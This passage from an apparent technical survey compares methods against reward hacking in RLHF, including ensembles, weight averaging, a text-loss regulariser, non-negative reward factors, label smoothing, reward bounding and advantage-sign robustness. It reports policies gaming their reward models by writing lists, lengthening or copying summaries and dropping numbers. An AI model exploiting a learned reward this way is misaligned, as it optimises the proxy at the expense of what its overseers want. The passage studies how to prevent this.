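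Reward models that shared a pretraining run disagreed less and tended to overrate the same answers, so ensembles of five models from different runs worked better. When 3-billion-parameter reward models were used to choose among sampled summaries, the chosen summaries beat the initial policy's 85.3% of the time with a single model, 87.3% with an ensemble from one pretraining run and 90% with an ensemble from five runs. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data judged these comparisons. Over-optimisation under reinforcement learning appeared greater when a separate language model was the judge, so the larger reward model probably shared some of the ensemble's errors.

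Even policies trained with the more varied ensembles had five faults. Policies trained to be helpful wrote about half their answers as lists, although only 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists. Summarisation policies trained on human preferences doubled the length of their summaries and copied much longer passages from the source. Those trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers. In each case all the ensemble members rewarded the change, so neither taking the minimum reward nor penalising variance could detect it. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but that far from the training data the members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

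The models' scores also need a common zero before they can be combined, because a model that happened to add 10 to all its scores for a prompt would never have the lowest score. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by adding a small loss proportional to the square of the sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls every model's scores towards the same centre.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the errors of the reward models in an ensemble are zero on average, a policy optimised against the ensemble approaches the performance of one optimised against the true reward as the ensemble grows. It also proves that adding models does not remove errors they share. The loss from a wrong reward can grow exponentially with the size of the error and with λ, the inverse of the KL penalty's coefficient.

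Running five reward models during policy training takes a lot of compute. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes several reward models and averages their weights, so only one network has to run. Averaging the weights of two arbitrary networks usually produces a network that performs badly, but when both are fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, performance tends to stay good along the straight line between their weights. On a summarisation task, a policy trained with the averaged reward model beat one trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time. Averaging should help most where each run has memorised different details of noisy labels. However, it offers little protection against shared bias, because the reward models must share a pretrained model, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that such ensembles are less varied.

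### Keeping the reward model's knowledge of language

A reward model's new final layer starts from random values. Early in training, its errors also change the layers below and can damage what they learned in pretraining. Yang and colleagues showed that this matters when data are scarce. When they trained on 8,000 comparisons, ordinary fine-tuning gave 65.1% accuracy on HHH-Alignment, a set of comparisons unlike the training data, while freezing the language model and training only the new layers gave 68.8%.

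Their remedy keeps the old final layer alongside the new one and trains both on the same internal state. The loss is

(1 − a) × (preference loss) + a × (text loss),

where a is 0.01 and the text loss rewards the old layer for giving the chosen answers a high probability. The internal state must therefore remain useful for writing text, which limits how far it can bend to fit individual preference labels. With this regulariser, accuracy on HHH-Alignment rose to 71.9%.

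The regulariser also improved policies. Yang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on 20,000 comparisons and used them to pick the best of up to 405 answers. The gold reward reached about 1.5 with the regulariser and 0.5 without it. Under PPO with no KL penalty, the gold reward soon fell with the ordinary reward models but kept rising with the regularised one. In a further test with 25% of the labels reversed, the gold reward with the regularised model still peaked above 1.0 and did not decline significantly afterwards. The method mainly addresses unfamiliar answers, but this last test suggests that it also makes wrong labels harder to memorise.

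### Rewards built from a few non-negative factors

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, change the form of the reward itself. An ordinary reward model adds up thousands of features with positive or negative weights. Theirs computes

r = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ_KΦ_K,

where θ_k measures how strongly an answer shows factor k, and Φ_k is the weight of that factor for all answers. None of these numbers can be negative. The model learns a probability distribution for each of them and maximises

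(expected log-likelihood of the labels) − η × (distance of the distributions from their priors).

The priors favour values near zero, so a factor keeps a large weight only if it helps to predict many labels. They also stop a single hard label from widening a reward gap indefinitely, because the improvement in fit levels off while the penalty for moving away from the prior keeps growing. IDS limits the effect of rare comparisons in much the same way, since with small steps it amounts to a penalty on squared weights. The benefits of the two methods may therefore partly overlap.

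On pairs whose rejected answer was deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score was 0.12, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary reward model. Preferring few factors does not by itself identify length as a bias, because the model would keep a length factor that predicted the labels well. The method was also robust to random noise, and its advantage was greatest when the researchers reversed 40% of the labels.

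The evidence from trained policies is weaker. Duan and colleagues report that two policies trained with PPO scored an average of 12.2 and 6.6 percentage points higher than the initial policy on eight benchmarks. However, their baseline averages do not match the individual scores in the same table. Averaging those scores gives gains of 7.5 and 0.2 points, and two benchmarks account for nearly all of the 7.5-point gain. Two experts also compared 50 pairs of answers and preferred the trained policy's answer 51% of the time and the initial policy's 31%.

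### The comparison with soft labels

Yang et al. and Duan et al. included constant smoothing among their baselines. The table shows accuracy after training on 40,000 comparisons. For each model, the first column gives accuracy on held-out pairs from the training source, and the second gives accuracy on RewardBench.

| Reward model | Gemma 2B, training source | Gemma 2B, RewardBench | Gemma 2 2B, training source | Gemma 2 2B, RewardBench |
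|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.8% | 64.5% | 74.5% | 75.7% |
| Constant smoothing | 68.5% | 61.1% | 74.7% | 76.6% |
| Ensemble | 69.9% | 65.2% | 75.1% | 77.8% |
| Text loss | 71.5% | 66.8% | 75.8% | 77.3% |
| Non-negative factors | 74.2% | 72.5% | 77.2% | 79.7% |

Constant smoothing made no clear difference on 8,000 test pairs from the training source, where the standard error is about half a point. On RewardBench, it hurt one model and slightly helped the other. Yang and colleagues found a larger benefit with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Smoothing raised its RewardBench accuracy from 68.2% to 72.1%, compared with 69.3% for an ensemble and 78.4% for the text loss.

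These results may understate what soft labels can do. Accuracy doesn't measure overconfidence, which is the main thing constant smoothing limits, and *GRAM* found a larger relative improvement in the policy than in accuracy. The smoothing baseline may also be flawed, because the formula that Yang and colleagues print applies both label weights, 0.9 and 0.1, to the recorded winner with opposite signs, which reduces it to 0.8 times the ordinary hard-label loss. This is probably a misprint, but if their code has the same error, their experiments didn't test smoothing. The Gemma 2B figures for ordinary training and smoothing are identical in the two papers, so they are not independent evidence.

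Yang and colleagues cite IDS as an alternative but do not test it. IDS would be simple to combine with either of their methods, the text loss or the non-negative factors, because both still use the cross-entropy loss on preferences, which accepts soft labels.

### Limiting the reward or the policy

A developer who can't retrain the reward model can still change how its scores are used to train the policy. The simplest step is to increase the KL penalty, though this restrains good changes to the policy as well as bad ones. Another is to bound the reward, for example by passing each score r through 1/(1 + exp(−r)). Raising the score from 0 to 4 then adds 0.48 to the reward, while raising it from 4 to 8 adds only 0.02, so the policy gains little from extreme scores. Because scores have no natural zero, the developer must first choose one, such as the score of a reference answer.

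In the three-option example, suppose options 1 and 2 have learned rewards of 0.5 and −0.5, and option 3 has an infinite one. After bounding, the rewards are 0.62, 0.38 and 1. A policy that starts with equal probabilities then chooses option 3 in 45% of cases at λ = 1, instead of always. At λ = 5 it still chooses option 3 in 84% of cases, because bounding leaves the ranking unchanged. For the same reason, bounding has no effect on best-of-n sampling. Smoothing the labels first could correct the ranking, and the bound would then limit any remaining extreme scores. However, bounding also gives excellent answers nearly equal rewards, which can slow learning.

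Changing how the penalty measures distance from the reference policy can help against rare but enormous errors. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed errors, a policy raised the probability of hugely overrated answers from one in a billion to 1%, yet its KL divergence from the reference policy was only 0.15 nats. The chi-squared divergence averages the square of the probability ratio π/π₀ over the reference policy's answers and subtracts 1. For the same policy it is about 100,000, so even a light penalty on it would rule out the change. The same penalty would also rule out an equal increase in the probability of excellent answers that the reference policy almost never wrote.

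A better optimiser could also reach a given reward with less drift. Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated the highest average learned reward that any policy can reach at each KL divergence. Best-of-n came close to this limit on two tasks, while policies trained with PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well below it.

### Checking the sign of each update

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Advantage Sign Robustness* (Ono, Ackermann et al., 2026) adjusts the policy's updates one answer at a time. As in GRPO, each answer's advantage A is its score minus the group's average. The update makes an answer more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. A reward error does the most damage when it reverses this sign, because the policy then learns to give an answer it should avoid.

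The method estimates how easily the sign could change. A reward model's final layer computes r = w·h + b, where h is the list of numbers that represents the answer, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Subtracting the group's average removes b and leaves

A = w·(h − h̄),

where h̄ is the average of h over the group. Changing the weights by a small amount δ changes A by δ·(h − h̄), which is at most the length of δ times the length of h − h̄. The smallest change that could reverse the sign is therefore

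Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖.

A small Δ means the answer scored close to average or its features are unusual for the group. Ono and colleagues then assume the weights could be wrong by up to ε and replace each advantage A with its worst value within that range, (1 − ε/Δ) × A. The table shows the effect at ε = 0.2.

| Original advantage | Distance from the group's average features | Δ | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
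| 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.1 | −2 |
| −0.5 | 4 | 0.125 | 0.3 |

The algorithm sets ε for each batch so that a chosen share of the answers, between 10% and 50%, has a Δ below ε. The paper describes the method as down-weighting unreliable answers, but the method reverses the updates for those answers, as in the last two rows.

Ono and colleagues compared the method with ordinary GRPO (in a variant that does not divide by the spread of the scores), a penalised ensemble of three reward models, the behaviour-supported method of Dai and colleagues, and AdvPO, a pessimistic method that estimates uncertainty from the reward model's last layer. The table gives win rates against reference answers, judged by a larger model.

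| Task and policy | Initial policy | GRPO | Ensemble | Behaviour-supported | AdvPO | Sign method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 40.4% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 78.3% | 58.1% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 50.0% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 63.1% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
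| Instructions, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 31.3% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen 2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 43.8% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

The sign method was best in five of the six settings, though some of the margins are within the variation between seeds. Its largest gain, 39 points over GRPO on Pythia 1B, comes mostly from avoiding a collapse late in training. If a developer stopped each run at its best checkpoint, the gain would be about 6 points (62.1% against 55.8% for GRPO). A judge from an unrelated model family ranked the methods in the same order.

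The ensemble did worse than GRPO in four of the six settings, and using larger members did not fix this on Pythia 1B. Its success in the earlier experiments therefore does not carry over to every set-up.

The sign method is sensitive to its main setting, the threshold ε. On Pythia 1B, the win rate was 60.0% when 40% of the answers fell below ε, but 20.3%, no better than GRPO, when only 10% did. With a very weak KL penalty, the gold reward collapsed under both methods. Most of the benefit seems to come from near-average scores rather than from unusual features, because weighting answers only by the size of their advantage gave a win rate of 54.3%.

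Ono and colleagues also increased the reward model's training data to 2.3 million comparisons and observed overfitting. GRPO then won 64.1% of its comparisons, while the sign method won between 43% and 56%, depending on its setting. These are single runs, but they suggest that the sign method does not repair an overfitted reward model. It also cannot detect a strong bias in the reward model, such as a strong preference for length, because small changes to the weights then leave the sign of the advantage unchanged. It is better suited to random errors and to unfamiliar answers whose scores depend on a delicate balance of features.

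The sign method needs neither the preference data nor a second reward model, so it works with a reward model that someone else trained, where smoothing is impossible. It also combined well with the reweighted reward model of Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama. On Pythia 1B, retraining the reward model their way raised GRPO to 57.6%, and using both methods gave 62.3%, though the retraining runs used one seed. Ono and colleagues did not test the sign method with soft labels. The two should in principle be compatible, because if smoothing shrank all the final weights by the same factor, Δ and ε would shrink equally and the method would treat every answer as before.
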